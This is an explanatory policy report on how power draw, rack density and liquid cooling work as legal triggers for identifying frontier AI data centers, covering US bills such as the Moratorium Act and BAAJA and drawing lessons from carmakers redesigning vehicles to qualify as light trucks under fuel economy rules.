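# How well power draw, rack density and cooling method identify frontier AI computing

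## What is inside an AI data center, and what a hardware proxy is

A data center is a facility that runs large computer systems, made up of servers (which do the computing), data storage and network equipment. American data centers used about 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the national total, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2025). An AI data center is one that runs chips specialized for AI. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks these sites through satellite images and public permits, counts a group of buildings as one AI data center if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart) and share a hardware owner or operator.

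Lawmakers who want to regulate the computing behind advanced AI care about how much AI computing a site can do, but outsiders can more easily observe how much electricity it draws and how it gets rid of heat. A hardware proxy is an easily observed physical feature that stands in for AI computing capacity. Some laws and bills already use power draw, the power supplied to each rack of servers, or liquid cooling as proxies. The condition that decides whether a rule covers a facility is the rule's trigger, and the number at which the trigger takes effect, such as 20 megawatts, is its threshold. Whether a trigger remains effective once firms start designing around it depends a good deal on the equipment in the building.

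### From chip to site

The arithmetic happens on chips, either graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or custom designs such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. A server combines several of these chips with ordinary processors, memory and networking. Servers sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over 2 meters tall. Rows of racks fill a hall, and halls make up a building. A site may have several buildings, with an electrical substation and rows of backup generators outside.

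Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use that figure in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* to calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage, cooling or the network between servers. Designers pack the chips tightly so that they can exchange data quickly, which raises rack density, the electrical power delivered to one rack. A current AI rack takes over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

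Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Fans and air conditioners can remove 10 kilowatts of heat from a rack, but air carries heat too poorly to remove 100. Modern AI sites therefore use direct liquid cooling, in which a coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips (in some designs the liquid submerges the equipment instead). The coolant leaves the rack and passes its heat to a loop of water, which carries it out of the hall. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, then releases the heat outdoors in one of two ways. It can move the heat into a second loop of water that partly evaporates in a cooling tower, or fans can blow outside air over its coils, which uses much less water. Both methods usually involve a lot of large outdoor equipment.

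### Watts and watt-hours

A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour is the energy used in one hour at a rate of one watt. Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, that is an average draw of roughly 1 gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts.

Triggers in megawatts refer to the rate of energy use, and a site has more than one such rate. Rated (or nameplate) capacity is the most a facility could ever draw, while peak load is the most it actually draws over some period. Wiseman (2026) reports that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes a similar distinction for servers alone, using three figures: the absolute maximum, the draw under the heaviest workload, and the draw under a typical mix of work. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site with a capacity of 25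 megawatts would then average 15 to 20, and whether a legal threshold of 20 megawatts covers it depends on which figure the drafter meant.

A power reading also depends on what the meter includes. IT power is the power that computing equipment uses. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI has estimated the ratios between the nested layers of power use in a data center full of Nvidia's GB200 servers at peak operation. The last column applies those ratios to a site that draws 100 megawatts.

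| What the figure includes | Watts per watt of AI chip | In a 100-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips alone | 1.00 | 41 MW |
| Whole servers | 1.53 | 63 MW |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | 1.74 | 71 MW |
| Whole site (facility power) | 2.44 | 100 MW |

The ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.4 in this example. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives about 1.3 as typical, and the 96 sites in the database in late 2026 fit that figure, with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power out of 19.6 gigawatts of facility power. The yearly average of this ratio, called power usage effectiveness, is usually a little lower than the peak ratio because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Older and more general-purpose facilities have higher ratios. Another report from the Congressional Research Service attributes roughly half of data center electricity demand to computing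 equipment and about 40 percent to cooling. On these figures, 20 megawatts of facility power supports roughly 10 megawatts of computing in an average data center and 14 to 17 in an AI data center.

### Measuring compute

Computing can be measured as an amount or as a rate. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of them a machine performs each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A rule about a model's training is based on total FLOP, but a rule about a building can only be based on FLOP/s, because the building has no total until someone runs something in it.

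AI chips differ in speed, so it helps to measure a site's capacity in a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. To calculate this, Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds up the theoretical peak speed of all the site's AI chips, for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, and divides by the speed of one Nvidia H100, about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The result is an upper limit on the site's performance. Epoch chose the 8-bit format with training in mind.

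Power is an imperfect stand-in for computing capacity. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has the most IT power of any AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, at 1,037 megawatts, and holds about 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 in Memphis draws less power, 946 megawatts, but holds 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, almost 50% more per megawatt. Ranking the two sites by power would therefore put them in the wrong order, though a power trigger would be unlikely to miss either at this scale.

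### Training, inference and the two meanings of "frontier"

AI companies use these machines mainly for training and inference. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers as it processes enormous amounts of data. The first and largest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Post-training then refines the model. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent frontier training run took around 10²⁶ operations and that a chatbot reply takes around 10¹⁴, a trillion times fewer.

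Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI computing went to running models. Much of the rest goes to experiments. At the three developers for which Ostrovsky shows estimates, the final training run used less than a quarter of research and development compute. The same chips can do all of this work, so a large AI data center may train a frontier model one month and serve customers the next.

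"Frontier compute" is also ambiguous, which affects almost every judgment about hardware proxies. It can mean the largest clusters at a given time, and Epoch AI finds that the record capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It can also mean enough compute to reach a fixed level of capability, such as a model being able to give serious help with a cyberattack.

The relationship between the two changes over time because computing gets cheaper and algorithms get better. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) expresses a model's performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money spent on training compute, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. As both functions improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it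 (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders can stay ahead (the performance effect).

The compute needed for a given AI capability falls each year, but nobody knows precisely how fast. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years at the slowest of these rates, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest. A handful of GPUs can be enough to run a trained model.

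A rule has to use one meaning or the other, even if its drafters never noticed the choice. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would have passed a fixed training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. In their median forecast, a threshold that moves with the largest training run, covering models within a factor of ten of it, would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Counts of data centers also depend on which kind of threshold is used. Among the sites in Epoch AI's records, one had reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in early September 2024, and about twenty had by the end of May 2026. Over the same period, the number with at least half the capacity of the largest site rose from two to five.

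### Why regulators use proxies at all

It would be better to regulate the workload directly, but outsiders can see only the building and its equipment. Epoch AI identifies AI data centers in satellite images by their combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Generators usually need air-quality permits, which often list their number and size. Epoch can also estimate a site's IT power from the number and size of its cooling fans, and it estimates that 80 percent of these figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

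What happens inside is much harder to learn. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data center does not identify the models on it. To identify them, the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy concerns, and separate AI work from everything else the site runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a system's location does not necessarily show who uses it, because many systems are available remotely through cloud services.

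A hardware proxy is also several steps removed from the risks that usually worry regulators. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for its risk, and training compute as a further step removed. Power draw and cooling method are another step removed, because they indicate only roughly how much training compute a site could supply. They can still be useful. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter for deciding where regulators should look more closely, and a filter can be cruder than a rule that permits or forbids something.

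### Three tests for a proxy

The first test is how often the proxy is wrong today. A miss is a facility that the rule was meant to cover but does not, and a false alarm is one that it covers but was not meant to. Suppose a rule applied to buildings with large cooling units outside. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data center has no obvious external fans but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, so it would be a miss. A big cloud facility full of ordinary web servers, with chillers outdoors, would be a false alarm. Raising a numerical threshold generally reduces false alarms but increases misses. How bad each error is depends on what the rule demands, since an unnecessary construction ban does much more harm than an unnecessary notification form.

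A proxy that is accurate today may not stay accurate once firms have read the rule, so a second test compares the cost of changing the feature while keeping the compute with the value of escaping the rule. Here, a redesign means a lawful change that moves a facility or product outside a trigger while keeping what the rule was aimed at. If a firm gets under a power threshold by removing half its chips, it loses half its compute, so the rule has arguably worked. But the firm may lose very little if it instead puts the same chips in two buildings with separate grid connections. Heim and Koessler make a related argument for using training compute as a trigger, which is that cutting it generally makes the model less capable.

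Epoch AI estimates capital costs at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion going to servers and networks and $12 billion to the facility, land and utility works. For a site with 100 megawatts of IT power, a redesign that made construction 10 percent more expensive would add about $120 million, or roughly 3 percent of the total. Many firms would pay that to avoid a year's delay, but few would pay it to avoid filing a report.

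The third test is how the first two answers change with time. The record for IT power at a single site doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while compute doubles every seven. This implies that compute per watt at the largest sites doubles in roughly two years, so a site just under a fixed 20-megawatt threshold could then hold about twice as much compute as it could now. Heim and Koessler find reasons both to raise and to lower compute thresholds as technology improves, and the same is true of power thresholds. If "frontier" means the largest clusters, the threshold will produce more false alarms, because the record site will have grown about fivefold in those two years and 20-megawatt sites will be further behind it. If "frontier" means a fixed capability, the threshold will miss more sites, because those below 20 megawatts will have more compute and the capability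 will require less.

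## Laws and bills that use power, rack density or cooling as a trigger

Most American rules and proposals that target large data centers identify them by power alone, usually to protect the electrical grid or the people who pay for it. The main exception is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026. It would halt the construction of AI data centers nationwide, and it defines them by a combination of power, rack density and cooling method.

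### The Moratorium Act's definition

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, according to the text from Senator Sanders's office, would ban building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress had passed laws that meet a long list of conditions. Among other things, those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release and ensure that new data centers do not raise electricity bills. The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

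The definition treats all buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites under common control, as a single facility. That facility is an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale" or if it meets a physical test. To meet the physical test, it must have a maximum rated capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts, and it must also either be able to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or have cooling that brings liquid to individual components or submerges them.

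Let A stand for AI use at scale, P for power above 20 megawatts, R for the rack feature and L for liquid cooling. The bill then covers a site whenever this expression is true:

A or (P and (R or L))

The table applies it to four invented sites.

| Invented site | A: AI at scale? | P: over 20 MW? | R or L? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW of dense, liquid-cooled racks | Makes no difference | Yes | Yes, both | Covered |
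| 100 MW of 12 kW air-cooled racks running AI | Depends on the meaning of "at scale" | Yes | No | Covered only if A is true |
| 19 MW of liquid-cooled AI racks | Depends on the meaning of "at scale" | No | Yes | Covered only if A is true |
| 30 MW liquid-cooled scientific supercomputer that runs no AI | No | Yes | Yes | Covered |

The physical test can miss a lot of AI hardware. An eight-chip H100 server fits in a 12-kilowatt rack. At 1.4 watts of facility power per watt of IT power, 100 megawatts can support almost 6,000 such racks, or close to 50,000 H100s. The 19-megawatt site could hold 11,000 to 17,000 H100-equivalents, assuming it gets as much compute per megawatt as the New Carlisle and Colossus 2 sites. That is 1 to 1.5 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, but still a large AI cluster by most standards.

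Whether the bill covers either site therefore depends on "at scale," which it does not define. The phrase could refer to the number of chips, the size of the models or the number of users, and these measures can give different answers. A site with 2,000 chips might serve a chatbot to a great many people but be far too small to train a frontier model. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas and inspect sites, so the government could probably find out what a site runs. But it does not let the Secretary decide how much AI work counts as "at scale," so the courts would probably have to decide.

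Because the use test doesn't define its scale, a firm can't design a building to fall just short of it. The test could therefore catch redesigns that escape the physical test, such as a building designed to draw 19.9 megawatts.

The bill bans construction, but its use test is hard to apply to a site that is still being built, because the test covers sites that "are used" for AI and an unfinished site is not yet used for anything. A court might decide that intended use is enough. If it did not, the physical test would decide nearly every case about a new site, and the use test would matter mainly for upgrades to existing ones. The physical test can be applied to an unfinished site because it depends on what the site is "designed or equipped" to do, which an inspector can usually learn from the plans.

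The supercomputer in the last row is a false positive if the aim is to govern AI. A bitcoin mine that drew more than 20 megawatts and submerged its machines in liquid would be another. The rack clause is also broad, because it refers to "a single server rack." A 25-megawatt data center full of ordinary 10-kilowatt racks would qualify if its builder wired just one rack position for 20 kilowatts. Few owners of large cloud facilities would want to rule out ever needing a rack with that much power.

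The power clause is clearer. It lists rated capacity "or" peak load, so a site is over the threshold if either figure is. A site with a rated capacity of 25 megawatts would count, however little power it drew on average. The bill does not specify whether to include cooling and other overhead, but its definition covers all the buildings and equipment on a site, which suggests that the threshold applies to facility power.

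The bill would also require quarterly public reports on every AI data center. The reports would have to include water use, noise and cooling chemicals, but not the number of chips or any measure of compute, so they would not help anyone check how well the physical test identifies AI capacity. A separate section would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers in countries without comparable laws. The definition of AI data center applies only to the moratorium section, so the term is undefined in the export ban.

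### Triggers that use power alone

In April 2026, Maine's legislature approved a bill, L.D. 307, to freeze approvals for data centers that need more than 20 megawatts. It would have been the first state law to stop large data centers. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management, the freeze would have lasted until October 2027 while a council studied the effects on the grid, electricity bills, air and water. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill the same month (Bernard, 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*).

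In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that paused new "hyperscale" data centers, an industry term for very large facilities like those cloud companies run. Some legislators wanted more, and on December 2 a bill with stringent rules for data centers was on its way to the governor, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). Over the summer, *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (Burns, 2026) had described legislation, then on hold, that would make large data centers buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030.

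A label such as "hyperscale" needs a number to work as a trigger, and legislators do not all choose the same kind. The next table compares several rules and proposals. The Colorado and California entries come from Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026), which describes the bills as of March.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | What counts toward it | Purpose |
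|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1577 | 0.5 MW | Installed capacity for IT equipment | Monthly energy and water reports |
| Utah draft definition | 10 MW and 100 MW | Contracted grid power plus on-site generation | Sorting data centers into two categories |
| Maine L.D. 307 (vetoed) | Over 20 MW | Power the site requires | Temporary freeze on approvals |
| GRID Act (US Senate) | 20 MW | Power demand | Protecting electricity customers |
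| California AB 2619, "hyperscale" class | Over 25 MW | Power consumption, alongside a minimum number of servers | Water-use estimates and reports |
| Colorado SB 26-102 | Over 30 MW, or over 60 MW for several data centers together | New peak load | Renewable power and long-term utility contracts |
| POWER Up Act (US Senate) | 100 MW | Projected peak demand | Federal rules for connecting to the grid |
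| July 2025 executive order | Over 100 MW | New load dedicated to AI | Faster federal permits |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 200, and they don't all measure the same quantity. Of the proposals in the table, only AB 1577 specifies IT power. It also requires more than 20 watts of IT load per square foot, but that threshold is so low that it mostly separates server rooms from offices and would not separate AI from other computing. The *GRID Act* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office, and the Moratorium Act both use 20 megawatts. The GRID Act applies only to private owners and operators, while the Moratorium Act has no such limit, so a government supercomputer could fall under it.

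Utah's draft is unusual in counting on-site generation. The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* (2026) adds a site's contracted power from its electricity provider to the rated capacity of the on-site generators that serve it. A legislative committee heard the proposal on August 19, 2026. Read literally, the sum appears to include backup generators, which could nearly double a site's figure. For example, a data center with a 60-megawatt grid contract and 60 megawatts of diesel backup would count as 120 megawatts and fall into the upper category, even though it would never use more than 60 megawatts at once.

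The draft also excludes any facility whose computers support a main business other than handling data. This sensibly excludes a hospital's server room, but it might also exclude a data hall where a carmaker trains driving software, however many AI chips it contained.

President Trump's order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, defines the facilities it covers by both power and purpose. They must need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or synthetic data generation. Because coverage brings a benefit, developers have a reason to exceed the threshold instead of staying below it, as they usually would. A developer planning 90 megawatts has a reason to plan 101 and describe the work as AI, so any bunching would appear just above the threshold. The order's reach is limited because state and local governments typically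 control where individual data centers go, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*.

### BAAJA and the exemption in S. 5848

The most important federal law in this area is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which Trump signed on December 3, 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills*, 2026). Much of it concerns permits for energy projects. It also directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need, and requires utilities to separately report the electricity they sell to data centers (Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026).

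The money would come largely through transmission charges, the fees for using high-voltage lines. Utilities would charge data centers more and use the proceeds to lower other customers' charges. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that data centers could pay $55 billion, about $35 billion more than under earlier policy. The size of these payments makes the definition of a data center important.

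The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' fact sheet on the bill, *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver Cheaper Energy*, places the duty on "data centers" and mentions no megawatt threshold. The current dispute is about what a facility does. On the day of the signing, the Senate passed S. 5848 by unanimous consent. S. 5848 would amend the new law to exempt data centers that mainly provide internet or cable access, telecommunications or related services. The House had not voted on it as of December 5. Johnson (2026), in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*, expected a vote around December 8, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

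Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposed BAAJA, argues in an analysis that Johnson quotes that the exemption might cover all cloud services, as well as companies that run AI models for customers, such as the providers of ChatGPT and Claude. Earthjustice calls the effect uncertain, and it has an interest in presenting the worst case. But the concern is plausible, because the exemption includes "information services," which existing communications law defines broadly enough to include storing, processing and retrieving information for customers over a network. Running a chatbot fits that description fairly well.

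Training a model does not fit the exemption, since no customer is using the model yet. If Earthjustice's reading is right, a site devoted to training would pay and a site devoted to inference would not, even if both contained identical chips. A company that does both could try to schedule enough inference at each site to qualify. A narrower reading is that Congress wants to exempt telephone exchanges and cable hubs, which also contain servers. Utah's draft exemption would be harder to apply to AI data centers, because it covers facilities "primarily used for telecommunications switching or transmission." An AI data center transmits its answers to users, but most of its equipment and power go to computing them.

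### Power as the target and power as a proxy

BAAJA is a grid rule: its data center provisions aim to protect the electrical system and the customers who share its costs. Power demand is the problem that such a rule addresses, not a proxy for something else. A hundred megawatts of web servers needs about as much from the grid as a hundred megawatts of AI chips, so there is little reason for a grid rule to cover rack density or cooling. If an owner responds by using less electricity, the rule has succeeded. More efficient chips do not weaken it either, because a 20-megawatt site puts the same load on the grid however much compute it holds.

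By this logic, a grid rule should treat a steel mill like a data center of the same size, but Congress has wavered on whether to do that. The Ratepayer Protection Act asks states to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the new power plants and lines that serve them. According to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*, an earlier version could have applied to any project with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more, but a committee limited it to data centers. The House then passed the narrower bill 417 to 3.

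The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) objected to this narrowing. It accepted that users of 100 megawatts or more should pay for their upgrades, but argued that the same rule should apply to all of them. The POWER Up Act takes that approach and, according to S&P Global, covers any "large-load facility" with a projected peak demand of at least 100 megawatts. Supporters of a narrower rule can reply that data centers account for much of the new demand and that other industries should not pay for a problem they did not cause. That is an argument about fairness and politics, since the load is physically the same whichever industry draws it.

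The Ratepayer Protection Act stalled in the Senate on September 30, with 57 of the 60 votes it needed (Broadband Breakfast, *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate*, 2026). The Democrats who blocked it argued that it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

Firms can try to redesign around grid rules too. If a 50-megawatt threshold applies to each facility separately, two 49-megawatt sites can escape it and together put more load on the grid than one site that the rule covers. Colorado addresses this with a 60-megawatt limit for several data centers together. The *protecting communities from data center impacts discussion draft* from Senator Markey's office has a 50-megawatt threshold and would let the Federal Communications Commission add "anticircumvention provisions."

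Rules for the grid and rules for AI also need different power figures. The cost of a transmission line depends on how much power a site takes through it, especially when demand is high. One federal bill on GovInfo covers data centers with more than 50 megawatts of peak demand behind a single grid connection. An AI site that ran entirely on its own gas turbines would have no grid connection, so it could fall outside that definition. This exclusion is reasonable in a rule about grid costs but would be a serious gap in a rule about AI, since the chips can do the same work wherever their electricity comes from. Utah's method, which counts on-site generation, would cover this site, though an AI rule would need to exclude backup generators.

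State bills mostly address data centers' effects on the grid and other local effects. Bernard, who tracks data center bills for an environmental justice network, finds that state proposals almost never address the harms of AI itself. In Congress, at least 13 of 43 data center bills mention AI in their titles. The Moratorium Act is the clearest attempt to govern AI by restricting data centers. Its findings include job losses and human extinction, but its conditions for lifting the ban also cover electricity bills and the environment.

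Which sites count as errors therefore depends on which of its aims is considered. The 30-megawatt scientific supercomputer is a false alarm for AI safety, but it affects electricity bills like any other load. The physical test does not cover the 100-megawatt site full of air-cooled AI racks, even though that site is a concern for both AI safety and electricity bills.

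## How carmakers changed vehicles to change their legal class

Laws that identify AI data centers by physical features are too new to show how firms will respond to them, but carmakers have had nearly fifty years to design around similar rules. Since 1977, American regulators have used features such as ground clearance and removable seats to tell light trucks from passenger cars.

### Why a vehicle's class matters

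The federal Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) program sets separate standards for passenger cars and light trucks. A company must meet each standard on average across all the vehicles it makes in that class. Light trucks have easier targets because, according to S&P Global, hauling and other work require larger, heavier vehicles that burn more fuel.

Suppose the target is 40 miles per gallon for a car and 30 for a light truck of the same size. A crossover (an SUV built like a car) that gets 33 miles per gallon helps its maker meet the truck target but would make the car target harder to meet. Moving it into the car class can lower both of the maker's averages, because the truck class loses one of its more efficient vehicles and the car class gains a less efficient one. S&P Global expected both averages to fall if regulators moved SUVs into the car class.

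The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) runs the program and sets the fines. It multiplies a company's shortfall in miles per gallon by ten, by the number of vehicles and by a penalty rate, as it explains in a proposal to change the rules (NHTSA, 2025). Congress cut that rate to zero in July 2025, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026), so a company can now miss the standard without paying a fine. The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, notes in its *Comments To National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2026) that a vehicle's class still affects some federal limits on air pollution.

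Customs law has a separate distinction between vehicles for people and vehicles for goods. In 2011 the import duty was 2.5 percent on a passenger vehicle and 25 percent on a cargo van. For a van with a customs value of $15,000, the duty would be $375 if it were classed as a passenger vehicle and $3,750 if it were classed as a cargo van.

### The physical tests for a light truck

The fuel economy law treats a vehicle as a passenger car if its maker built it "primarily" to carry up to ten people, unless it can also operate off the highway. Congress left the specific tests to NHTSA, which wrote them in 1977. The agency read "primarily" as "chiefly" because carrying people is a substantial purpose of almost every vehicle.

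Under these tests, a vehicle could become a light truck through its function or its off-road ability. On function, any one of five features was enough:

- seats for more than ten people
- temporary living quarters
- an open cargo bed
- more space for cargo than for passengers
- seats that came out to leave a flat floor

The off-road test had two parts. The vehicle needed either four-wheel drive or a gross vehicle weight rating above 6,000 pounds, which is the maker's figure for its loaded weight. It also had to meet at least four of these five minimums:

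| Measurement | What it describes | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Approach angle | Steepest slope the front end can meet without scraping | 28 degrees |
| Breakover angle | Sharpest crest the underside can clear | 14 degrees |
| Departure angle | Steepest slope the rear end can clear | 20 degrees |
| Running clearance | Height of the underside above the ground | 20 cm |
| Axle clearance | Height of the axles above the ground | 18 cm |

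The five measurements were sensible proxies in 1977. Ford and International Harvester, which both made trucks, told NHTSA that the measurements would separate off-road vehicles from the rest. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the agency rejected requests for more criteria because vehicles with the other suggested features already met four of the five.

The flat-floor test also made sense at the time. Passenger vans of the 1970s had the same chassis, springs and suspension as cargo vans, and removable seats were an easy way to recognize them. NHTSA later widened the test to cover any vehicle with three rows of seats that fold or stow to leave a flat floor. The agency now finds that no vehicle in the light-duty fleet derives from a cargo van in this way, but minivans and three-row SUVs still pass the test. It argues that a third row of seats is a sign that a vehicle is for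 carrying people.

### What carmakers built

NHTSA says the two classes led carmakers to nearly stop making station wagons, which counted as cars, in favor of minivans and crossovers, which counted as trucks. It has more detailed evidence on ground clearance. For model year 2024, the agency combined carmakers' compliance reports with owner's manuals, brochures and specification sheets, then looked at vehicles that had passed the off-road test by meeting exactly four of the five measurements.

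Of these vehicles, 98.9 percent failed the same measurement, the approach angle. The other 1.1 percent were all versions of a single model. About two-thirds of the vehicles had an approach angle below 20 degrees, and some designs went as low as 14. A low front end reduces air resistance, so a steeper approach angle increases fuel use. The rule required vehicles to meet only four of the five measurements, so carmakers could skip the one that hurt fuel economy. NHTSA considers the approach angle especially important off the road, because the front of the vehicle reaches an obstacle first.

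The figures show which measurement carmakers gave up, but they don't prove NHTSA's conclusion that carmakers gave these vehicles the other clearance features solely to put them in the truck class. Some buyers like to sit high or need clearance for snow, so some of the vehicles might have had those features anyway. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also objects that NHTSA has no direct evidence that the vehicles cannot drive on sand, mud, snow or dirt roads. The evidence would be more convincing if many models had a running clearance of 20 or 20.5 centimeters and few had 19.5, because the threshold would then be the most likely reason.

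### Did buyers want SUVs anyway?

Light trucks rose from 19.3 percent of the market in 1975 to 64.7 percent in model year 2024. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation attributes the increase to demand for seating, towing, cargo space and off-road ability that ordinary sedans do not offer. S&P Global likewise expected a change of legal class to have little effect on demand for these vehicles. NHTSA describes its tests as only one of several likely causes.

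The market share is weak evidence for either side because it is measured by legal class. A family that bought a station wagon in 1975 and a crossover in 2024 may have wanted much the same thing both times, but the statistics show a switch from a car to a truck.

The timing is also ambiguous. NHTSA finds no clear year-to-year trend in the truck share in the years before its 2010 and 2012 rules, then a steep rise. The class tests were decades old by then, so they cannot explain the timing by themselves. But the 2010 and 2012 rules raised fuel economy targets, which made it more valuable for a vehicle to count as a truck.

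Comparing versions of the same vehicle would help to separate the effects of demand and regulation. If a carmaker raised only the American version of a crossover by a centimeter or two, buyers' tastes would be an unlikely explanation. Stricter tests for what counts as a truck will also provide evidence. If carmakers lower vehicles that can no longer qualify, they probably added the height to meet the old tests, and if they keep the height, buyers probably wanted it.

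For now, it seems more likely that the rules shaped the details of SUVs than that they created the demand for them. But those details were enough to weaken the rules, because a crossover that would have sold well anyway gets the easier target once its maker adjusts it to count as a truck.

### The 2026 change

In its 2010 and 2012 rules, NHTSA considered changing the tests that determine whether a vehicle counts as a truck. It recognized that carmakers might make "more deliberate redesign efforts" to move vehicles into the truck class, but decided to wait and see. It proposed new tests in December 2025 and signed a final rule on September 25, 2026.

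NHTSA's final rule, *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), amends the vehicle classes along with the fuel economy standards. In it, NHTSA blames earlier "regulatory distortions" for designs that neither matched demand nor consistently improved fuel economy. Cuccio (2026), in *Your Truck Could Be Considered A 'Car' Thanks To This Federal Rule Change*, calls the old line between cars and light trucks a loophole and expects some trucks to be reclassified as cars.

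The December 2025 proposal contained three main changes to the tests, all starting with model year 2028, though the final versions may differ. The first would drop axle clearance and require vehicles to meet all four of the remaining off-road measurements. The second would abolish the flat-floor test. The third would create a new way to qualify, based on how much a vehicle can carry and tow:

work factor = *a* × (loaded weight rating − empty weight) + *b* × (combined weight rating − loaded weight rating)

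The combined weight rating is the maker's limit on the total weight of the vehicle and a loaded trailer, so the first term represents payload and the second represents towing capacity. NHTSA counted towing more than payload, so *b* is larger than *a*. To count as a truck, a vehicle would need a work factor of about 5,500 pounds.

S&P Global expected the proposal to move minivans and most three-row SUVs with car-like bodies into the car class, probably including the Ford Explorer and Hyundai Palisade. Some versions of the Chevrolet Tahoe and Ford Expedition, which have separate truck-style frames, could stay in the truck class because they can tow more. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation said "a large number of vehicles" would change class.

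The new test may also lead carmakers to redesign vehicles. NHTSA assumed that vehicles within 200 pounds of the threshold would meet it, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation took this to mean that carmakers would redesign them. To qualify a vehicle, a carmaker might only need to make a towing package standard equipment. NHTSA notes that some of these packages are little more than wiring and a hitch, and that they have little effect on fuel economy.

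The trade group complained mainly that carmakers would have "effectively no lead time." Model year 2028 can begin as early as January 2, 2027, 99 days after NHTSA signed the final rule, while carmakers plan their designs years ahead. The group asked for several years' notice. Its complaint is weaker for fuel economy, where CAFE fines are zero, than for pollution limits, where violations can still bring large penalties.

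The group also suggested that vehicles should have to meet only three of the four remaining off-road measurements. This would undo most of the change, because vehicles that had met every measurement except the approach angle would still qualify, and they make up 98.9 percent of the vehicles that NHTSA was worried about. As a less preferred option, the group suggested lowering the minimum approach angle to between 18 and 20 degrees. At 20 degrees, only about a third of those vehicles would qualify.

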